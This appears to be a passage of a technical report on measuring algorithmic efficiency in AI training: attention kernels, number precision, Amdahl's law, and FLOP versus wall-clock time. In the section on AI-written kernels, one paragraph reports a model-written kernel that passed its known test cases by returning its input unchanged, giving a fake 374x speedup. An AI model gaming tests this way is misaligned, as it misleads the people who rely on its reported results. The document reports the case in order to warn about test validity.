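On an H100, the forward pass's matrix products would take 2,048 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials. On a B200, the matrix products and exponentials take equally long, so the kernel slows down whenever the two don't overlap. In the backward pass, on-chip memory traffic takes 30% longer than the matrix products, and doing fewer FLOP would not help.

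To relieve these bottlenecks, Zadouri and colleagues' kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units, which adds FLOP but frees the overloaded exponential units. In the backward pass, pairs of processing units share data, which cuts the time spent on on-chip traffic from 3,328 to 2,688 cycles. Another technique starts the longest tiles first so that no unit finishes long after the others. On an H200, a variant of the H100 with more memory, this reordering alone made standard multi-head attention 4–8% faster with exactly the same arithmetic.

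FlashAttention-4 reaches 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. The top speed of attention rose 2.2-fold from the H100 to the B200, while the chips' peak rose 2.3-fold. Much of the work on this version went into keeping utilization from falling on the new chip. An analyst who credits the whole 2.2× to hardware assumes that someone will write such a kernel for every new generation of chips.

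Published speedups also depend on the baseline. In the forward pass, FlashAttention-4 was 1.1–1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques in cuDNN, and a blog post on *FlashAttention-4* describes the latest version as similar in speed.

The attention kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 settings on a B200 GPU. For causal attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, it was 8.0% faster in the backward pass but 1.5% slower in the forward pass. Some of the speedup comes from doing fewer FLOP, because the kernel skips arithmetic on tiles that causal attention ignores.

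### Padding GPT-2's vocabulary

A much simpler change can save as much time as a new attention kernel. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its last layer computes a score for each of them. Andrej Karpathy raised the vocabulary size to 50,304, the next multiple of 64, in nanoGPT, his small program for training GPT-2. The 47 extra entries correspond to no token and add 0.09% to the last layer's arithmetic, but he reported that training sped up by about 25%.

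PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers* explains why padding a matrix can speed up computation. GPUs handle matrices most efficiently when their dimensions are multiples of certain numbers. The rows of a matrix with 50,257 columns are misaligned in memory, which slows the GPU's reads and writes. Padding made products involving this matrix nearly three times as fast.

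PyTorch's engineers timed changes to nanoGPT on a server with eight A100s. The original code took 143 milliseconds per batch. Replacing its attention code with FlashAttention cut this to 113 milliseconds, making training 1.27 times as fast. Padding the vocabulary then cut it to 87 milliseconds, making training a further 1.30 times as fast. In an earlier test of nanoGPT, Pasqualin and Gschwind had cut the time from 154 to 130 milliseconds with another fused attention kernel.

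### From one kernel to a whole run

A faster kernel saves time only in the part of the run that uses it. If that part takes a share f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole run:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If attention takes half of a training run's time, making attention 5.7 times as fast makes the whole run 1.7 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast attention kernel could only double the run's speed.

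That is close to what Dao and colleagues measured. Training GPT-2 medium to nearly the same perplexity took 11.5 days with Megatron-LM and 6.9 days with FlashAttention, a speedup of 1.7×. If attention sped up 5.7-fold as in the kernel test and nothing else changed, attention must have taken about 49% of the original training time. Training with Hugging Face's software took 21 days, 3.0 times as long as with FlashAttention. The kernel alone could explain that difference only if attention had taken 81% of the time, so the Hugging Face code was probably slower in other ways too. The gain was much smaller for BERT, an older language model, which they trained on texts of 512 tokens. Training it took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with the code behind NVIDIA's speed record.

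The law can also be used to check reported figures. PyTorch's post describes the matrix products in nanoGPT's last layer as taking most of the training time. A threefold speedup saves two thirds of a kernel's time, and padding saved 26 of 113 milliseconds, so these products probably took about 39 milliseconds before padding, or roughly a third of the training time.

Each faster attention kernel leaves less time for the next one to save. After FlashAttention, attention would take only about 14% of the time in the GPT-2 medium run, so making it another 1.3 times as fast would speed up the whole run by about 3%. Multiplying the speedups of successive attention kernels would therefore greatly overstate progress in training time. However, attention's share of the time rises with the length of the text, and for very long texts a faster attention kernel speeds up the whole run by almost as much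 as it speeds up attention.

### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems now write and tune kernels. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that generates programs with Google's Gemini models and selects the best ones with automated tests. The agent found a better way to split up a large matrix product used in training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time.

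The matrix product did not change, so the number of FLOP stayed the same. Chip-hours fell by 1%, which would save about 28,000 GPU hours on a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, or $56,000 at $2 an hour. Engineers also saved time, since the agent took days to do work that had taken experts weeks.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers while improving the model's quality. This is a much larger gain over a whole run, but the announcement does not break it down, so some of it may come from doing fewer FLOP. It is also not a measurement at fixed performance, because the model's quality changed.

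Attention is a harder test because experts have already optimized it heavily. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA let a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on an attention kernel for seven days. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The final kernel reached 1,668 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. The test covered only the forward pass, not the backward pass, which has 2.5 times as much matrix arithmetic.

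NVIDIA's agent had a library of documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose agent little more than a goal and access to a B200, and told it not to look at existing kernels. The agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and on 8 of 10 operations its kernels were 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as the best open-source library. Its attention kernel was 1.14 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 in the backward pass but 0.77 times as fast in the forward pass, where NVIDIA's agent-written kernel was 1.18 times as fast in the same tests.

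The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that attention kernels written by an AI system called KernelSeek were 1.10 times as fast as the fastest available alternative on the H100's generation of chips and 1.07 times as fast on the B200's. The lead was larger against weaker baselines. On the B200's generation, cuDNN was the fastest alternative in 92 of 124 settings, and it was faster than KernelSeek's kernels in some common ones.

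Test results can also be misleading if an agent finds a way around the tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite a model-written kernel that was supposed to set negative numbers to zero but returned its input unchanged on the known test cases, for an apparent speedup of 374×. They independently checked every kernel in their own comparison.

Companies already use AI-written kernels in production. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for training and running recommendation models. The kernels are competitive with expert-written ones and take hours instead of weeks to develop. An AI-written kernel that only matches the expert version saves engineers' time but doesn't reduce the FLOP or chip-hours of a training run.

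Attention has limited room left to get faster. NVIDIA's agent-written kernel already runs at 1,668 trillion FLOP/s, 74% of the B200's peak, so it could become at most 1.35 times as fast with the same FLOP and number format. If attention takes 14% of a run, as in the GPT-2 example, reaching the peak in both the forward and backward passes would shorten training by about 4%.

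## How should an operation in lower precision be counted?

A FLOP count gives a 4-bit multiplication the same weight as a 32-bit one, although chips can do the 4-bit one many times faster. Over the past decade, developers have moved most of the arithmetic in training from 32 bits to 16, then to 8, and in some recent models to 4. How much of this shift appears as algorithmic progress depends on the unit and on whether the comparison accounts for the accuracy lost at lower precision.

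### How number formats work

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits and mantissa bits:

value = (−1)^sign × mantissa × 2^exponent

The exponent bits determine the range of sizes that a format can represent, and the mantissa bits determine how closely spaced its numbers are.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
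| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.008 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.001 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

Apart from zero, FP4 can represent only 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

Circuits for numbers with fewer bits are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. On average, the AI chips in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) were about 8 times as fast at peak in 16-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Circuit size explains only part of this, because chip makers also built special matrix units for the lower-precision formats. On the H100, halving the width from 32 to 16 bits raises peak speed 15-fold.

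Narrow numbers also take less time to move, so a memory-bound operation can take half as long with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

### Keeping low-precision training stable

Many of the numbers inside a model are too large or too small for a narrow format, so the software divides them by a scaling factor before rounding. Suppose a group of numbers being converted to FP4 shares one factor, and the largest is 12. The factor is then 2, which brings 12 down to FP4's maximum of 6. A value of 0.4 in the same group becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. If the largest number were 1.2, the factor would be 0.2, and 0.4 would become exactly 2. A single outlier can therefore cause the small numbers that share its factor to round to zero, and smaller groups reduce how many numbers it can affect.

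Many early FP8 systems used one scaling factor for a whole array. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used one for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, has an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so it uses about 4.5 bits to store each number.

The running total in a matrix product needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied, because it is the sum of thousands of small terms. DeepSeek found that the FP8 units of its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of the total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel limits this error by moving the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products.

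Developers also keep a high-precision copy of the weights, since each training step changes them only slightly. In BF16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, because the next number the format can represent is about 1.008. DeepSeek stored this copy in FP32. It also kept attention, normalization, the embeddings, the output layer and the gates that choose between experts in 16 or 32 bits.

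NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes further measures that training in FP4 needs. One is stochastic rounding, which turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into zero otherwise, so the average stays correct. Ordinary rounding would always turn it into zero. Another is the random Hadamard transform, which mixes neighboring numbers so that outliers spread across the group. NVIDIA also kept about 15% of the network's linear layers, mostly near the end, in BF16.

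### From 16 bits to 4

Mixed-precision training, which does most matrix products in 16 bits and sensitive steps in 32, became the norm as chips with dedicated 16-bit units spread. NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed FP8 for training in 2022, according to PyTorch, but Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) noted in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that leading models such as Llama 3 still used BF16.

DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model trained in FP8. DeepSeek reported that, on two smaller models, FP8 training kept the loss within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training, which is within normal variation between runs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the sizes of these models as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

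The loss gap is larger in FP4. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reduced it from 0.94% to 0.59% by adding a correction. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final gap to BF16 was just under 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter model. When every layer was in 4 bits, training of the smaller model became unstable after 300 billion tokens and failed. The ranking of the recipes did not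 settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can favor the wrong recipe.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what its developers believe is the largest NVFP4 training run so far. At three points in the run, they switched a copy of the model to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This is a weaker test than training a second model in BF16 from the start, because the copies had already been trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit precision.

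### Peak speed and measured speed

Most published speedup figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. The table compares 8-bit and 4-bit training with BF16 on the same chip. The matrix-product figures are from NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Transformer-Based Models for Low-Precision Training*, which times the layers of a 15-billion-parameter protein model. The first set of whole-run figures is from NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, and the second is from PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan*.

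| Speed relative to BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, GB200 | 2× | 4× |
| Peak, GB300 | 2× | 6× |
| Matrix products, excluding conversion of the inputs (B300) | – | 4.01× |
| Matrix products, including conversion (B300) | 1.74× | 2.69× |
| Whole training run (NVIDIA) | 1.33× | 1.59× |
| Whole training run, Llama 3 70B on B200s (PyTorch) | 1.22–1.28× | – |

On the B300, the GPU in the GB300 system, 4-bit matrix products have a speedup of 4.01×, about two thirds of the sixfold peak advantage. Converting the inputs, which includes scaling them and applying the Hadamard transforms, cuts the speedup to 2.69×. The rest of the run, including attention and communication between chips, gains less or nothing. By Amdahl's law, NVIDIA's two sets of measurements would be consistent if the matrix products took about 60–70% of the BF16 training time, although the tests may have used different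 models and chips.

If a run becomes 1.59 times as fast while the relevant peak throughput rises four- to sixfold, utilization falls to between 27% and 40% of its former level.

The comparisons above measure speed without holding the final loss fixed. The cloud company Lambda instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to a set loss on eight B200s. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that FP4 was 13% faster than FP8, although FP4's peak throughput is twice as high. The report's table lists the longer time under FP4, so its two entries are probably swapped.

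### Three ways to count the same operations

Nominal FLOP, the usual unit, ignore the format, so DeepSeek-V3's total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be the same in FP32 or FP4.

A bit-weighted count multiplies each operation by its width. Kumar and colleagues write the cost of training N parameters on D tokens at P bits as

cost = (6/16) × N × D × P

Weighting each operation by its bit width relative to 16 bits gives the usual 6ND for 16-bit training and half that for 8-bit training. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore have used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ 16-bit-equivalent FLOP if all of its arithmetic had been in FP8. Analysts can apply the same weighting to chips and express price trends in bit-operations per dollar.

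Like a FLOP count, this figure can be calculated from a description of the run alone. But it assumes that speed is inversely proportional to width, which is often untrue of real chips. The H100's 15-fold speedup from 32 to 16 bits would count as only twofold. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, 6-bit numbers have the same peak speed as 8-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers are either four or six times as fast as 16-bit ones, depending on the chip. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that halving the precision usually gives less than a twofold speedup.

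Chip-hours and dollars include whatever speedup a run actually achieves, but the result applies only to that chip and that software.

### Lower precision as a smaller model

All of these units can mislead if the low-precision model ends up worse. Kumar and colleagues measured the loss of quality by training 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits. In the standard scaling law, they replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number:

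N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The formula has a cube because rounding affects the weights, the activations and attention separately, and the three effects multiply.

"Scaling Laws for Precision" concludes that 7–8 bits gives the lowest bit-weighted cost for a given loss. P/(1 − e^(−P/γ))³ reaches its minimum in that range when γ is about 4.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Bits per effective parameter |
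|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 16.9 |
| 8 | 65% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 15.8 |

By this formula, a 4-bit model needs 3.7 times as many parameters as a 16-bit one to reach the same loss on the same data. Its nominal FLOP count rises by the same factor, while its bit-weighted count falls by only 6%.

Better training methods soon changed these numbers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula predicted low-precision results poorly, and proposed one that treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately. *QuEST* (2025) kept the effective parameter count but used a better rounding method, which moved the optimum to about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count. Research can therefore lower the optimal precision even when the chip stays the same.

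Kumar and colleagues rounded numbers only in the forward pass. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (*Quartet*, 2025) trained with both passes in 4 bits and added a second penalty, a reduction in the effective number of tokens. With their method, a 4-bit model behaved as if it had 64% of its parameters and 94% of its data, relative to FP8. Making up for both takes 1/(0.64 × 0.94), or 1.66, times as many FLOP. If operations are weighted by bits, a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one, so the total is 0.83 times that of FP8. Castro and colleagues measured a training speedup of up to 1.8× over FP8 for the linear layers. At that speedup, training with the extra FLOP would take 0.92 times as long as in FP8, so most of the speedup goes into recovering the lost quality. They fitted these penalties on models with only 30 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for large ones.

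### A comparison at fixed loss

Suppose training in 8 bits instead of 16 requires 10% more tokens to reach the same loss. The table applies this to the earlier example run of 10²¹ FLOP, first with a doubling of speed and then with the 1.33× speedup that NVIDIA measured for a whole run in FP8.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit, 2× speed | 8-bit, 1.33× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
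| Bit-weighted FLOP | 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Chip-hours | 694 | 382 | 574 |
| Dollars at $2 an hour | $1,389 | $764 | $1,149 |

If speed doubles, FLOP efficiency falls by 9% while time efficiency rises 1.8-fold, so analysts using the two units would disagree about whether the change was progress. At the measured speed, time efficiency rises only 1.2-fold, but the gain is still 1.8-fold by the bit-weighted count.

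A 10% penalty is realistic, because small differences in loss can take a lot of data to close. NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4. Closing that gap of roughly one percentage point took 36% more tokens with MXFP4. At that rate, DeepSeek's limit of 0.25% corresponds to 8% more tokens.

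Closing the remaining 1.5% gap between NVFP4 and BF16 would take about 1.6 times as many tokens, enough to cancel the whole 1.59× speedup. With the 0.81% gap that Agrusa and colleagues achieved on their larger model, it would take about 1.28 times as many tokens, leaving a net speedup of about 1.24×. These are rough extrapolations from a single comparison, and developers can reduce the gap without training on that many more tokens. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, switching to BF16 for the last part of training recovers much of it.

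The penalty also depends on the measure of performance. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when trained in NVFP4 and 62.62% when trained in FP8. If that score were the target, FP4 would need almost no extra tokens. On coding tests, the model scored 56.7% with NVFP4 and 59.5% with FP8, though NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains the difference.

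### Who gets the credit, the chip or the research?

An analyst has to decide whether to credit the gain from lower precision to hardware or to algorithmic progress. One reason to credit hardware is that a narrow format saves little arithmetic time without circuits built for it. Kumar and colleagues simulated low precision on H100s by rounding the numbers, and their runs got no faster. Another is that chip makers have taken over work that researchers first did in software. DeepSeek asked for chips that could apply scaling factors to small blocks of numbers directly, and Blackwell chips do this.

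The case for crediting the research is that low-precision circuits were not enough on their own. NVIDIA's software had supported FP8 training for some time before DeepSeek-V3, yet *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* notes that no large open model had used it. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money, and cites DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as evidence. The circuits were not enough for FP4 either. In their shortest runs, Castro and colleagues got losses between 4.8 and 7.0 with three earlier methods adapted to FP4, compared with 3.5 with their own method. They also say that a straightforward implementation of their method would have been slower than 16-bit training.

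The gain requires both the chip and the recipe, so how much credit each gets depends on which came first. Suppose a 4-bit recipe makes training 1.59 times as fast on a new chip and has no effect on an old one. Whichever of the new chip and the recipe is released second appears to add the full 1.59×. An even split would credit each with √1.59, or about 1.26×, but nothing in the data supports choosing that split over another.

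Holding the chip fixed at least gives a consistent rule, under which DeepSeek's FP8 gain on the H800 and Lambda's 13% gain on the B200 both count as algorithmic progress. Many published comparisons don't separate the effect of the format from that of the chip. NVIDIA reports that 512 GB300 GPUs using NVFP4 trained Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200 GPUs using FP8, but both the chip and the format changed. NVIDIA also attributes a gain of up to 3.2× over its previous generation to hardware, training recipes and software together. An analyst who counts the format change as algorithmic progress has to measure the hardware trend at a fixed format to avoid counting the same gain twice.

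## When do fewer FLOP fail to save time?

A new model design can need fewer FLOP and still take as long to train, if the chip runs it more slowly. For two models trained to the same performance on the same chip,

gain in time = gain in FLOP × (new model's FLOP/s / old model's FLOP/s)

where FLOP/s is the speed that each run sustains. If a design needs a quarter of the FLOP but runs at a quarter of the speed, a FLOP count shows 4× progress and a clock shows none. This error is the opposite of the one with FlashAttention, which does slightly more arithmetic and finishes much sooner.

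### Models that change rank with the unit

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) collects cases where a model looks efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Researchers often report only one measure and assume that the others would lead to the same conclusion. The paper concentrates on parameter count, FLOP and speed. A Universal Transformer, for example, applies the same layer repeatedly, which reduces the number of parameters but saves no arithmetic, so it looks efficient next to a standard Transformer by parameter count but inefficient by FLOP.

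Ranking models by accuracy for a given number of FLOP can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy at a given speed. Dehghani and colleagues compared two image classifiers with similar numbers of FLOP and parameters, one with 48 layers and the other with fewer but wider layers. The deeper model had the better trade-off between accuracy and FLOP. It lost that advantage when they measured milliseconds per image, because layers have to run one after another, while a GPU can do the work within a wide layer in parallel. Across published image classifiers, EfficientNets were among the most accurate for their FLOP, but Swin Transformers were the most accurate for their speed on a V100.

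FLOP and time agree much better across variants of a single design. Dehghani and colleagues varied the size of the patches into which a Vision Transformer, a Transformer for images, divides its input. With the smallest patches, the model needed 78.5 billion FLOP and 7.17 milliseconds per image; with the largest, 0.93 billion FLOP and 0.11 milliseconds. FLOP fell 84-fold and time 65-fold, so a FLOP count would have been a reasonable guide to time. But measures of algorithmic progress mostly compare different designs. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of language models in use, also reports that FLOP counts often fail to predict real speed.

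### Depthwise convolutions

MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, which hold most of the efficiency records in Hernandez and Brown's study, save FLOP with depthwise convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Inside a network, the image consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers. A regular 3 × 3 convolution computes each output channel from all the input channels, while a depthwise one uses only a single input channel, so with 128 channels it does 128 times less arithmetic. Designers usually combine the depthwise convolution with a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position.

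The depthwise convolution still has to read and write every number in every channel. The table applies the roofline rule to an H100, for one 56 × 56 image with 128 channels of 16-bit numbers. It leaves out the filter weights, which all images in a batch share.

| | Regular 3 × 3 | Depthwise 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP (million) | 925 | 7.2 | 103 |
| Bytes moved (million) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
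| FLOP per byte | 576 | 4.5 | 64 |
| Attainable speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 13.5 | 192 |
| Shortest possible time (microseconds) | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Together, the depthwise and 1 × 1 convolutions need 8.4 times fewer FLOP than the regular convolution, but when run as separate kernels they take at least 1.07 microseconds, which is 14% longer. If the chip's arithmetic were slower relative to its memory, with a machine balance of 30 FLOP per byte instead of about 330, the pair would be about six times as fast as the regular convolution.

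Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this difference between chips in *ShuffleNet V2* by timing small image classifiers on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti GPU and a phone processor. They counted a multiply-add as one FLOP, as most papers on image classifiers do.

| Model | FLOP per image (million) | Error | GPU speed (batches per second) | Phone speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 569 | 29.4% | 247 | 6.5 |
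| MobileNet v2 | 300 | 28.0% | 180 | 8.9 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 292 | 28.5% | 164 | 10.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 299 | 27.4% | 255 | 11.8 |

MobileNet v2 uses about half the FLOP of MobileNet v1 and is more accurate. It is 37% faster on the phone but 27% slower on the GPU. ShuffleNet v2, which Ma and colleagues designed for speed, is 1.8 times as fast as MobileNet v1 on the phone and only 3% faster on the GPU.

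Memory traffic is only part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues also varied the structure of small test networks at constant FLOP. When they replaced a single convolution with four smaller ones in sequence, speed on the GPU fell from 2,446 to 752 batches per second, because the GPU had to start and synchronize more kernels and could do less in parallel. Speed on the phone processor fell by only 4%. In another test, they split the channels into eight groups that did not mix, which allowed more channels for the same FLOP. The network ran 3.9 times slower on the GPU and about 30% slower on the phone processor. The GPU slowdowns were smaller for wider networks, which give the GPU more work per kernel.

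### How much of the gain in image classification survives?

Training times show the same pattern. In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a range of image classifiers for 100 epochs each on eight GPUs, including their own RegNet models and ResNet-50, a 2015 design that uses regular convolutions.

| Model | FLOP per image (billion) | Training time (hours) | Error |
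|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 23.2% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.4 | 11.7 | 24.9% |
| EfficientNet-b2 | 1.0 | 18.4 | 23.4% |
| EfficientNet-b4 | 4.2 | 65.1 | 21.2% |
| RegNetY-4.0GF | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.6% |

EfficientNet-b2 nearly matched ResNet-50's error with a quarter of the FLOP, but it took 1.5 times as long to train. EfficientNet-b4 took 3.9 times as long as a RegNet with about the same FLOP. Radosavovic and colleagues found that running time on GPUs can correlate more closely with the number of activations than with FLOP. EfficientNet-b4 produces 48.5 million activations per image and the RegNet 12.3 million. Moving the extra activations takes time, and storing them takes up GPU memory, so EfficientNet-b4 also had to train on smaller batches.

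The comparison is somewhat unfair to EfficientNet, because EfficientNet-b2 reached an error of 20.2% with its designers' longer and more elaborate training procedure. But older designs also improve with better training. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) applied modern training methods and small design changes to ResNets. The resulting models matched the accuracy of EfficientNets and ran 2.1 to 3.3 times as fast on GPUs. One of these ResNets needed 40 billion FLOP per image, twice the 20 billion of EfficientNet-b5, but took 2.86 seconds in their speed test on V100s while EfficientNet-b5 took 8.16.

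*EfficientNetV2* (Tan and Le, 2021) revised EfficientNet to train faster. Replacing the depthwise convolutions in the early layers of EfficientNet-b4 with regular ones raised its FLOP from 4.5 to 7.5 billion per image, but its speed on a V100 rose from 155 to 216 images per second and its accuracy rose slightly. Replacing them in every layer raised the FLOP to 34.4 billion, and the model still processed 206 images per second, although its accuracy fell. Early layers have few channels and large images, so a regular convolution there adds little arithmetic relative to the data it moves. Tan and Le then ran an automated search for new designs, scoring each candidate on its accuracy, training time per step and number of parameters.

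The tests also show that the time saved by cutting FLOP can depend on batch size. Training EfficientNet-b6 on images 380 pixels wide instead of 512 cuts the arithmetic of its convolutions by a factor of about 1.8. On a V100 with the same batch size, training sped up only 1.3-fold, from 29 to 37 images per second. The smaller images also freed enough memory to double the batch size, and speed then reached 52 images per second, 1.8 times the original.

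None of these papers reports how long every record-holder since AlexNet takes to reach the same accuracy on one chip, so the gain in time to compare with the 44× gain in FLOP has to be estimated from separate measurements. Bianco, Cadene and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures*, timed models on a single Titan Xp GPU in batches of 64 images. AlexNet took 0.15 milliseconds per image, MobileNet v1 0.53 and ShuffleNet 0.56. Radosavovic and colleagues measured EfficientNet-b0 at 34 milliseconds for 64 images on a V100, or 0.53 per image. The table divides each model's saving in epochs by its time per image relative to AlexNet.

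| Model | Gain in FLOP | Gain from fewer epochs | Time per image (AlexNet = 1) | Estimated gain in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 3.5 | 2.3× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 3.7 | 1.0× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 3.5 | 6× |

By this estimate, GPU time fell about 6-fold over seven years, so it halved roughly every 32 months instead of every 16. All of the gain came from needing fewer epochs, since EfficientNet-b0 takes longer per image than AlexNet. The low utilization that Hobbhahn measured for EfficientNet-b0 also implies about a 6-fold gain.

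These figures are rough because they use the time to classify images, not to train on them, and the software and model versions may differ. The estimate for EfficientNet is probably too high. AlexNet would have taken less than 0.15 milliseconds on a V100, which is faster than a Titan Xp. EfficientNet-b0 also does relatively worse in training. In the tests by Radosavovic and colleagues, it took 36% less time than ResNet-50 to classify images but only 4% less time to train. Better kernels for depthwise convolutions would raise the estimate.

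On a phone, more of the reduction in FLOP turns into time saved. *ShuffleNet* (2017) reports that a small version of its model ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet on a phone processor, at similar accuracy. Based on FLOP alone, it would have run 18 times as fast.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts language models save FLOP by using a small component called a router to pick a few subnetworks, or experts, for each token. Dehghani and colleagues found that Switch Transformer, an early model of this kind, offered a better trade-off between quality and cost than a standard Transformer, whether they measured cost in FLOP or in speed. But they warn that the large FLOP reductions from sparse designs like this don't produce equally large speedups. Routing takes time, and splitting a batch among experts leaves each expert with fewer tokens to process at once.

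We can use the roofline rule to work out how splitting the batch affects speed. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, each a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and sends each token to two of them. A batch of 4,096 tokens gives each expert 128 tokens on average. The GPU has to load each expert's 34 MB of weights for only those 128 tokens, which gives about 120 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 330 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed.

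| | All 64 matrices for every token | Two experts per token |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP (trillion) | 8.8 | 0.27 |
| FLOP per byte | 1,365 | 120 |
| Shortest possible time (microseconds) | 8,894 | 761 |

The sparse layer needs 32 times fewer FLOP than a dense layer with the same parameters, but it is at most 12 times as fast. A batch of about 12,600 tokens would bring each expert up to the machine balance and restore the full 32× speedup, provided the router spreads tokens evenly. If it sends more tokens to some experts, the GPUs that hold the others have to wait.

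All the experts also take up memory, even though each token uses only a few. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters fill 1.34 TB, so storing the weights alone takes at least 17 GPUs with 80 GB each. Developers therefore place experts on different GPUs, and sending each token's activations to its experts and back takes time without adding any FLOP.

Good engineering can avoid much of this slowdown. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by its reported GPU hours gives about 330 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. A dense model trained in 16 bits at 30–50% utilization on similar chips would sustain about 300–490 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore in the normal range, although it did much of its arithmetic in FP8, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high.

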